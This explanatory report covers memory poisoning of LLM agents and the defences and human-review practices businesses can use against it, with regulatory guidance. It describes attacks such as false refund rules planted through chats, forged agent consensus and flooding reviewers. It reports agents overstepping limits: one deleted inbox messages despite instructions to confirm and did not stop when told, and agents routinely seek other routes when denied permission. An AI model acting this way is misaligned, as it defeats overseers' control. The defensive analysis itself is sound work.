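A stricter filter can keep out more false entries, but it may also keep out true ones. In one experiment in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), the filter rejected all 23 candidate entries. No poisoned entry got in, but the agent had no long-term memory to use. Ahad and colleagues report that A-MemGuard, another published defence, blocked 80% of legitimate compliance documents and missed half of the false ones. That test was small, but a business could hardly use a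 filter with error rates near these.

AWS recommends a grounding check, which scores a model's output against a reference text and rejects it if the score is too low. The result depends on the choice of reference. Suppose a session summary includes a customer's false claim that opened items qualify for a refund. The summary would pass a check against the chat, where the customer made the claim, but fail one against the approved refund policy. AWS rightly suggests running the check before the output enters the memory service.

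### Why confidence and agreement prove little

AWS lists it as a common mistake to ask an agent how sure it is and store only the confident answers, because a model can sound confident about something it made up. The problem is worse once a false rule is in memory, because the agent then has a written source for its answer and good reason to be confident in it. Its confidence reflects how well the answer matches the entry, not whether the entry is true.

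Agreement among several agents has the same weakness if they all read the same memory. Statisticians have a standard formula for how many independent opinions a group of correlated ones is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. If ten agents all copy one stored price, ρ is 1 and they are equivalent to a single agent. Even when ρ is 0.5, ten agents are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

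The value of OWASP's advice to validate new entries with other agents or trusted sources therefore lies mostly in the trusted sources. OWASP's threat list includes an attacker who forges messages showing that the agents have reached a consensus, and a retailer that trusts a vote among its agents would also be vulnerable to this attack. Checking an entry against the approved policy provides better evidence than a vote, even if many agents agree.

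### Reading the current price or policy

The surest protection against false stored prices is to never use stored prices for payments. Before booking a charter flight, for example, an agent can request the operator's current quotation and ignore any price in memory. The memory can still hold the customer's preferred airport and the quotation's reference number.

Software should perform this lookup every time, rather than let the model decide whether to. In Nakayashiki's experiment, models that could choose which records to check opened the critical one only about one time in five. At 4,000 refund requests a day, the retailer's system would look up the policy about once every 22 seconds, a trivial load for a database. If the database is down, the software should hold the refund until the database is working again, because the policy in memory may be false.

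Some useful facts have no system of record, such as a supplier's remark that deliveries will be late in August. For these, a memory system can favour entries from trusted sources when it searches. Aegis does this by adding a trust score to the similarity score:

score = (similarity weight × similarity) + (trust weight × trust)

Internal entries have a trust value of 0.7 and untrusted ones have 0. With the product's standard weights of 0.60 for similarity and 0.15 for trust, an internal entry gets a bonus of 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105. An untrusted entry can still outrank it if its similarity is higher by more than 0.105 / 0.60 = 0.175. Karunanidhi's false statements repeated the wording of the question, and their similarity was higher by about 0.32. The standard setting therefore made almost no difference, as 31.7% of answers were correct with it and 30.0% without it.

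Increasing the trust weight to 0.35 and reducing the similarity weight to 0.45 raised the required advantage to 0.544 and correct answers to 47.5%. But when Karunanidhi labelled the true evidence as untrusted and removed the false statements, the same setting cut correct answers from 85.8% to 4.2%, because the search no longer returned any of the evidence. A shop with this setting could fail to retrieve anything its suppliers had told it by email. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how much of the context window untrusted entries may fill, but has not yet tested this.

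*Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory* (Zang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested quarantine by source with 11 models. Quarantine stopped nearly all attacks that arrived through tools, such as a web search, but gave limited protection against attacks through user messages. This limit matters for the retailer because its false rule might well come from a customer's chat.

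The researchers also tested a number check, which quarantines a new entry if its numbers conflict with those in an existing trusted entry. For example, it would quarantine a charter price of $0 if a trusted entry listed $18,000. In a test with one model and 500 background entries, the number check reduced successful attacks by more than quarantine by source did, but correct answers without an attack fell by 8 percentage points. Quarantine by source left correct answers unchanged and cut the attack success rate from 52% to 37%. The number check would also quarantine a shop's real price changes, because the new price would conflict with the old one.

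Existing products handle some conflicts between entries. In Zang and colleagues' tests of four memory systems, switching on their built-in conflict handling reduced the attack success rate by 10.6 to 24.8 percentage points, with little effect on ordinary answers. Between 17.6% and 29.7% of attacks still succeeded.

Defences also affect tasks in which nobody is attacking, and these are the vast majority. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured this effect on ordinary conversations. One defence used a model to judge whether each retrieved entry was trustworthy. It withheld only 2.2% of the entries it judged, but 14.9% of questions lost at least one. Reviewers checked a sample of 50 withheld entries and found good reason to withhold only two. The share of correct answers did not change measurably, although the study could have missed a change of a few percentage points.

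Running that filter together with three other defences used 4.5% more tokens, which most businesses could easily afford. The withheld entries are a bigger concern for a retailer. If one of them records a refund already paid on 3 May, an agent that relies on memory might pay the customer twice. Bhowmik's experiment can't show how often this would happen, because it used questions about personal conversations and involved no payments.

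### Limits, tolerances and separate approval

The payment software can reject an agent's request regardless of the information the agent relied on. These checks work best as ordinary code outside the model, because a model can fail to follow a rule that exists only in its instructions, as the crypto-wallet tests showed.

A fixed limit caps the loss from a single mistake. It is simple to set up because it doesn't depend on the correct price, but any payment below the limit passes. A fraudster could also get around a $10,000 limit on single payments by splitting a $200,000 invoice into 25 payments of $8,000. In a related scenario from OWASP, a rogue agent routes a fraudulent transaction through several agents with fewer privileges, whose separate approvals together bypass the manual check. The software should therefore also add up payments by supplier and by invoice.

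A price tolerance compares the proposed price with an independent one:

deviation = |proposed price − independent price| / independent price

In the currency example, the rate in the agent's memory is $1.30 per euro and the market rate is $1.10. The stored rate is 18.2% above the market (0.20 / 1.10), so a 2% tolerance blocks the trade. That tolerance allows rates up to $1.122, which includes the bank's offer of $1.11, 0.9% above the market.

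The tolerance reduces the most the company can lose on a million-euro purchase from $200,000 to $22,000. An attacker who plants a rate of $1.12 can still make the company overpay by $20,000, and could do so again on the next purchase. A tighter tolerance would reduce the maximum loss further, but could block good trades when the market moves between the quote and the payment. A shop's list prices don't change from minute to minute, so there the software can require an exact match.

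The tolerance should apply to prices that are too low as well as too high. A company that checks only for overpayment would miss the free charter flight, where it is the seller and the price is 100% too low.

Separation of duties means the agent proposing a payment can't also approve it. The agent submits a request, and a separate process with its own access to official records decides whether to pay. If an invoice shows a new bank account, the agent can report it but can't add it to the supplier register. An employee adds the account only after confirming it with the supplier by calling the number already on file. The payment software sends money only to accounts in the register, so it won't pay a false account held only in the agent's memory.

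A second agent can act as the approver only if it has its own sources, which Seymour Cash lacked when it accepted the forged board papers. OWASP also recommends explicit user approval whenever an agent uses a tool for a financial function. The retailer approves 1,200 refunds on a normal day, so to follow this advice it would need a large staff or an exemption for small refunds.

### Applying the controls to the false refund rule

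Suppose the retailer's 1,200 normal refunds average $120, for a total of $144,000 a day. The false rule adds 200 refunds of $60, or $12,000, which raises the total by 8.3% to $156,000. The table shows what each control would do.

| Control | Effect on the false rule |
|---|---|
| Approval of new rules | An employee compares the rule with the approved policy and rejects it, so the retailer pays nothing |
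| Official policy applied to each request | Agents refuse the 200 refunds even if the false rule is in memory |
| $500 limit per refund | All 200 refunds pass |
| $150,000 limit per day | Holds the last $6,000 of refunds, most of which the retailer owes |
| 5% alert on the daily total | Goes off at $151,200 |

Employee approval can catch a false rule only if the rule is submitted to the employee for review. Employees don't review notes of past refunds, so the retailer also has to stop agents from treating those notes as policy.

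Applying the official policy to each request also depends on the available data. The order record shows the purchase date, so software can block every refund after day 30, but the record may not show whether the customer has opened the box. A customer who returns opened headphones on day 20 could still get a refund if the agent records them as unopened.

The value of the 5% alert depends on how much the daily total normally varies. If daily totals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2%, the alert goes off by chance about twice a year and has a 95% chance of catching the false rule on its first day. In the earlier example, the number of refunds had a standard deviation of 100, or 8.3%. If the dollar total varies as much, the alert goes off on more than one normal day in four and misses the false rule on about one day in three. Staff will soon learn to ignore an alert that goes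 off so often by chance.

Counting only refunds on opened items would work better than counting all refunds. The approved policy allows none, so 200 in one day would stand out even if the total number of refunds varies widely. If approved refunds take two days to go out, an alert at the end of the first day could stop all $12,000, although the customers would already have their confirmations.

Automatic detectors of memory attacks have a similar problem with false alarms. One detector in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) missed 31 attacks and raised 62 false alarms, which was 10.3% of the sessions without an attack. At that rate, a business with 4,000 refund requests a day would get about 410 false alarms a day. The rate varied greatly with the agent's other defences, so a business has to measure it on its own system. In one setup the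 detector raised false alarms in 40 of 80 sessions without an attack, while in five of the seven setups it raised no false alarms.

### Quarantine, rollback and tracing

Once the retailer suspects that the refund rule is false, it should stop agents from reading the entry and hold any refunds that have not gone out. Quarantining the entry is better than deleting it at this stage because the retailer may need it as evidence. AWS's memory service similarly keeps outdated entries and marks them as invalid.

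AWS also recommends a circuit breaker. When a check finds a hallucination, the system flags everything the agent saved in the current session and instructs the other agents to discard what they read. This suits errors detected within minutes. If the retailer finds the false rule after six days, most of the damage will have occurred in earlier sessions, which the circuit breaker would not flag.

For older errors, OWASP recommends regular snapshots of the memory, so that staff can restore a version from before the false entry. Restoring that version removes the false rule and the 1,200 notes that agents saved about wrong refunds, but also six days of valid entries, such as new addresses and records of complaints. The restored memory won't show which customers got refunds during those days, so agents must check the payment system or they may pay some customers twice.

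Tracing takes longer but preserves more of the memory. It requires logs that link each entry and payment to the entries that the agent had read:

1. Start with the false rule and find every entry that an agent saved after using it.
2. Do the same for those entries, and continue until no new ones turn up.
3. List every refund that relied on any of these entries.
4. Check each refund against the approved policy, since some customers qualified anyway.

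Some entries will mix true and false information, such as a summary containing both a customer's new address and the 90-day rule. *memorywire*'s recovery tool quarantines such entries for a person to sort out instead of deleting them automatically.

After a repair, the retailer should confirm that the memory changed. Chen and colleagues compared copies of the memory from before and after each session, and did not accept the agent's own report or a successful tool call as proof of what it had stored. The retailer can make the same comparison and check that the valid entries are still there.

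All of this assumes that the retailer controls every agent that read the rule. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that an organisation loses this control when its agents deal with those of other firms. A customer's shopping agent may also have saved the 90-day rule, and could keep requesting refunds on opened items after the retailer deletes the rule from its own memory. The retailer can refuse those requests, but only the customer or her agent's provider can correct the agent's memory.

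## Human review of high-risk actions

Some of these controls depend on a person, such as the employee who approves a new refund rule or calls a supplier about a changed bank account. In human review, a person allows, changes or refuses an action that an agent proposes, or checks completed actions later. The retailer gets 4,000 refund requests a day, so its staff can't examine each one closely. It has to single out high-risk actions, those that cost a lot, are hard to reverse or affect many customers.

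### Choosing what a person reviews

The table applies six criteria to examples from earlier sections. Each criterion misses at least one costly mistake, so a business needs several of them.

| Criterion | Sends to a person | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | A purchase of a million euros | 200 wrong refunds of $60 |
| Reversibility | A crypto transfer to a stranger | Shares bought twice by mistake, which the owner can sell |
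| Number of customers affected | A refund rule for all customers | One $200,000 invoice paid to a fraudster |
| New payee | A supplier's changed bank account | A bad exchange rate from the usual bank |
| Departure from usual prices | A charter flight at $0 | Refunds of normal size under a false rule |
| Change to a stored policy | The 90-day refund rule | An old $89 price that nobody has touched |

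Reversibility works best as an adjustment to the other criteria. A company might set the review threshold at $5,000 for card payments but $500 for crypto transfers, because it has little chance of getting the crypto back.

The software should apply the criteria using official records rather than the agent's figures. Otherwise the $0 charter flight would fall below any dollar threshold. Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Impact is a sensible test, but an agent's report of uncertainty is as unreliable as its confidence. A mismatch between the stored price and the official one is a better warning sign.

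Small payments can also add up to a high-risk action. The software could count how many refunds rely on the same memory entry and send it to a reviewer after the first 20. At 200 wrong refunds a day, a reviewer would receive the false rule in less than two and a half hours. Genuine rules would also trigger this check, but only once each.

### Approving a payment, sampling payments or approving a rule

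Human approval before an action can prevent the whole loss, but the reviewers' work grows with the number of actions. The payment software has to hold the action until somebody answers, and it shouldn't treat silence as approval. Telling the model to ask first is not enough, as the ElizaOS tests showed. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

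A reviewer may also need to correct an action instead of just accepting or refusing it. Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers both a confirmation and a "return of control", which lets a person change the details before the action goes ahead. An employee could use the second option to replace a supplier's outdated account number with the right one.

Sampling means checking some completed actions. It takes far less work than checking them all and suits errors that repeat, such as a false refund rule, but it rarely catches a single bad payment. If a company checks a random 1% of its invoice payments, it has a 1% chance of checking a particular payment to a fraudster, and the money will already have been sent.

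Reviewing the rule takes the least work, but the reviewer may never see a rule that software created while merging two notes. A retailer that approves its rules therefore still has a reason to check a sample of its refunds.

### What a random sample finds

While the false rule is in memory, the retailer approves 1,400 refunds a day, and 200 of them are wrong. Suppose a reviewer checks a random 1%, or 14 cases. The chance that at least one is wrong is:

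P(at least one) = 1 − C(1200, 14) / C(1400, 14) ≈ 89%

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b cases from a. On a busier day with 2,600 refunds, 200 of them wrong, the 1% sample is 26 cases, and the chance that it includes at least one wrong refund is about 88%. The chance barely changes because the sample contains two wrong refunds on average on both days.

A reviewer can draw a wrong refund in her sample and still miss the error. She sees that the customer returned opened headphones on day 74. If she looks up the rule in the shared memory, she finds that opened items qualify for 90 days and passes the refund. She would pass all 1,400 for the same reason, so a larger sample wouldn't help. If she checks the approved policy instead but overlooks half the errors, she has about a 65% chance of catching at least one on the first day. If she overlooks none, her chance is 89% on the first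 day and almost 99% after two days.

She also has to consider that the error may have a wider cause. If one or two cases out of 14 are bad, she should trace them to the false rule and the other refunds it caused, even though it would be easy to correct them and move on.

Reviewers should sample refusals as well as approvals. If a false rule makes agents refuse 200 refunds that the retailer owes, checking approved refunds will not reveal any of these errors. If agents refuse 3,000 requests in total that day, a 1% sample of refusals contains 30 cases, including two of the wrongful refusals on average.

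### What the reviewer needs to see

For the headphones, the reviewer needs four pieces of information.

| Information | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Refund $60 for opened headphones, day 74 | Agent's request and order record |
| Stored fact | "Opened items get a full refund within 90 days" | Shared memory |
| Provenance | Summary of a customer chat; no employee approved it | Memory log |
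| Current official value | Unopened items only, within 30 days | Approved refund policy |

Suppose the reviewer sees only the agent's summary: "Customer qualifies under the 90-day policy. Refund $60?" The summary can accurately describe the agent's reasoning even if the 90-day policy is false, so a careful reviewer could still approve the refund. The software, not the agent, should fetch the official policy for the reviewer to check.

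OWASP recommends giving reviewers AI-assisted explanations so that they can decide faster, but a model that has read a false refund rule will use it to explain a refund. In one of OWASP's own scenarios, an attacker makes a business assistant replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's. The user, who trusts the assistant and has no independent account number to compare, personally sends the wire transfer. The Singapore document also cites Google DeepMind's warning about attacks that present harmless-looking summaries to reviewers.

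Poor approval screens already cause problems with coding agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds of them.

Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that more transparency doesn't always make oversight easier, and that tools should highlight important actions and unexpected behaviour. A reviewer can compare a 90-day refund window with a 30-day one in seconds when the two are shown together, but she is likely to miss the difference in a ten-page log.

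### What UK consumer law requires

UK consumer law holds a business responsible for its AI agent's actions, as it does for an employee's, even if another company supplied the agent. The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces that law, warns in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that businesses that break it can be fined up to 10% of worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

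The CMA advises businesses to have a "human in the loop" who actively checks that the agent makes correct decisions. For refunds, it says someone with appropriate experience should regularly review exchanges with customers, particularly the time limits and amounts due. According to *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, a commentary by the law firm RPC, the guidance isn't legally binding but shows what the CMA expects when it uses its enforcement powers.

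Regular review of past exchanges is closer to sampling than to approving every refund. The CMA doesn't say how many cases to check or how often. A retailer that checks a sample of 14 refunds a day against its approved policy would seem to be following the advice. Checking them against the agents' shared memory would be much less useful, because that memory may contain the same false policy the agents acted on. The CMA gives the example of an agent that ignores an extended returns policy, so reviewers should look for customers who got too little as well as those who got too much.

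The CMA also wants businesses to correct problems quickly, especially if an agent deals with many people. It suggests refining the agent's prompts or workflows. If the problem is a false rule in shared memory, changing the prompt might not be enough, and the retailer would also have to remove the rule.

Separate rules apply when a customer's own agent makes a purchase. Downes, in *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know*, an article for the consumer group Which?, reports that UK payment regulation requires "active consent" at the point of sale. She says this is a main reason fully autonomous shopping agents aren't readily available there.

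### What FINRA expects of US broker-dealers

FINRA oversees US broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or themselves. Its binding Rule 3110 requires each member firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system tailored to its business, whether or not the firm uses AI.

FINRA's *GenAI*, a section of its 2026 oversight report, lists agents acting "without human validation and approval" as a risk. It suggests that firms consider where to put human oversight, how to track agents' decisions and how to restrict what agents can do. It says firms "may wish to consider" whether agents raise new supervisory questions, so it doesn't require a person to approve each trade.

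Firms still have good reason to take the suggestions seriously. GRC Report's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI, Cyber Risk* notes that FINRA's report creates no new rules but indicates what the regulator will examine in 2026, including how firms manage AI in practice. A firm whose trading agent doubled a position because of a false record might have to explain why its supervision under Rule 3110 was reasonable. Its explanation would be stronger if someone regularly compared the agent's holdings with the broker's record.

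Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a law firm's summary, finds the new report much more specific about monitoring than the one for 2025. FINRA now mentions reviewing prompts and outputs over time, keeping logs, recording the model version used and having people check for errors. These records would help a reviewer find when a false holding first affected a trade.

In a later FINRA post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, chief regulatory operations officer Greg Ruppert describes the kinds of agent that firms are starting to explore, including ones that devise trading strategies and execute trades with varying levels of human oversight. The post adds no requirement about which trades a person must approve, and under its disclaimer, it creates no new legal or regulatory duties.

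### Voluntary advice from OWASP

OWASP's voluntary guide recommends explicit user approval of agents' financial actions. It also recommends automating low-risk approvals and reserving human review for high-impact tasks. A business can follow both recommendations only if it treats some financial actions as low-risk, or if one approval can cover many of them.

OWASP treats an overloaded reviewer as a security weakness. In one of its scenarios, an attacker floods reviewers with tasks and false deadlines until they rush their approvals. For example, somebody who wanted a fraudulent $9,000 invoice approved could first send fifty harmless ones just above the review threshold. OWASP suggests limiting the number of requests each person receives, ordering them by risk and spreading the work among reviewers. If the queue fills up, the software should hold the remaining payments, because releasing them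 could pay the fraudulent invoice without review.

OWASP also recommends flagging high-risk decisions that reviewers first refuse and later approve under suspicious conditions. This could catch an agent that resubmits the same refund with a new explanation. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another way to proceed when denied permission, so repeated requests may not involve an attacker.

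### How well people catch mistakes

In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, a coding agent that can ask for permission before it runs commands. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

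An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Human review by the testers stopped only six that the classifier allowed, so using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

These figures need some caution because Anthropic was making the case for its own automated mode, and the testers, who weren't working on their own projects, had little to lose from a bad command. Reading computer commands is also harder than comparing a purchase date with a refund policy. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate for refund staff, but their attention also seems likely to decline over a long queue.

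In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That could be a sensible response to mostly harmless commands, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Some of these rejections must reflect taste, but the difference suggests that people give more thought to one substantial decision than to a stream of small ones. This supports asking the refunds manager to approve a refund rule instead of hundreds of individual refunds.

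People also approve purchases they didn't ask for. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Participants who had to approve every action spent an average of about eight seconds on each. They blocked 60% of the unrequested actions, but about a third of the participants approved an unrequested $25 airport lounge pass.

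Asking fewer questions didn't make people stricter. When a model handled eight harmless actions automatically, participants blocked 54% of the actions they hadn't requested. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Each person in this group saw about 11 prompts, but the group blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions. Of the 148 that went ahead, people had approved 133 when asked.

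Part of the difference may come from who saw the prompts, because participants who chose "never" for private information got no prompts about it, which left the more permissive ones to answer. Yan also recruited extra people for this group after the initial random assignment. The money wasn't real, and some participants may have just liked the idea of a lounge pass. The result is still a problem for a shopping service that counts an "ask" rule as protection.

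Field data suggest a similar pattern. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in each person's earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. The average number of comments on the code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects didn't rise over the period, so the reviewers hadn't just become more lenient with everyone.

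Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of code quality. If the agents improved, more approvals and fewer comments would be reasonable. The median time from proposal to review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because changes waited longer in the queue, not because people studied them longer.

Reid and colleagues describe how such a decline can happen. Automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's output, leads reviewers to stop forming their own view of the task. Repeated requests then wear down their attention until they approve by reflex, and over time they may lose the skill to spot mistakes. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when short of time. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect fatigue rather than confidence in the agent.

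*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that businesses check whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or take no longer when cases become more complex. It also recommends rotating reviewers between tasks and keeping them separate from anyone who benefits from the approval. At the retailer, a manager whose bonus depends on quick refunds shouldn't review them.

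The most direct way to test reviewers is to put known errors in their queue. Once a week, the retailer could insert a fake refund request for an opened item on day 74 and see whether staff reject it. Payment software would have to block these test refunds even if a reviewer approved them.

### Weighing the cost of review against the loss

If each refund takes five minutes to review and staff time costs $30 an hour, one review costs $2.50. The table compares the yearly cost of each form of review with how much it could save of the $72,000 that the false rule costs over six days.

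| Form of review | Yearly cost | Largest saving |
|---|---|---|
| Approve all 1,200 refunds on a normal day | About $1.1 million | $72,000 |
| Check 1% of refunds at the end of each day | About $11,000 | $72,000 if refunds go out two days later, $60,000 if they go out at once |
| Approve four rule changes a year, at half an hour each | $60 | $72,000 |

Approving every refund would pay for itself only if it prevented more than 15 such incidents a year. Reviewing the sample would pay for itself if it prevented one incident every five or six years, assuming the reviewer finds the error on the first day. Approving rule changes costs so little that the retailer has no good reason to skip it.

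For a single action, review is worthwhile if:

chance of error × chance the reviewer catches it × loss prevented > cost of review

If one action in 1,000 is wrong and the reviewer catches half the errors, reviewing a $60 refund costs $2.50 and saves an average of three cents. Review breaks even at $5,000, or at $50,000 if the reviewer catches only 5% of errors. With the same error rate and a 50% detection rate, a 15-minute phone call to confirm a new bank account before paying a $200,000 invoice costs $7.50 and saves an average of $100.

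Review also causes delay, but the delay often costs little. If refunds normally take two days to go out, staff can review them in that time without delaying customers further. Holding the million-euro purchase for an hour exposes the company to a change in the exchange rate. If the rate typically moves by 0.5% in a day, it moves by about 0.1% in an hour (0.5% / √24), which is roughly $1,100 in either direction. That risk is small compared with the $200,000 overpayment that review could prevent. Delay becomes expensive when nobody responds. For example, if an €8,000 invoice sits in a queue past its ten-day discount period, the company loses the €160 discount.

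### When automated limits do better

A person who approves nearly everything adds cost and delay but stops few errors. Software applies the 30-day refund limit as reliably to the thousandth request as to the first. Anthropic also found that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in automated mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so different kinds of work may explain some of the gap.

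If an automated limit in the payment software is faulty, it will miss the same kind of error every time, while a tired reviewer might miss it one day and catch it the next. Software also can't tell whether a caller who reports a new bank account really works for the supplier. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

The software can alert a person when its decisions look unusual. Claude Code's automated mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. A retailer could alert the refunds manager after the payment software rejects twenty refunds for the same reason. She would find the 90-day rule in the memory entry behind the rejections and remove it, without having to decide each case separately.
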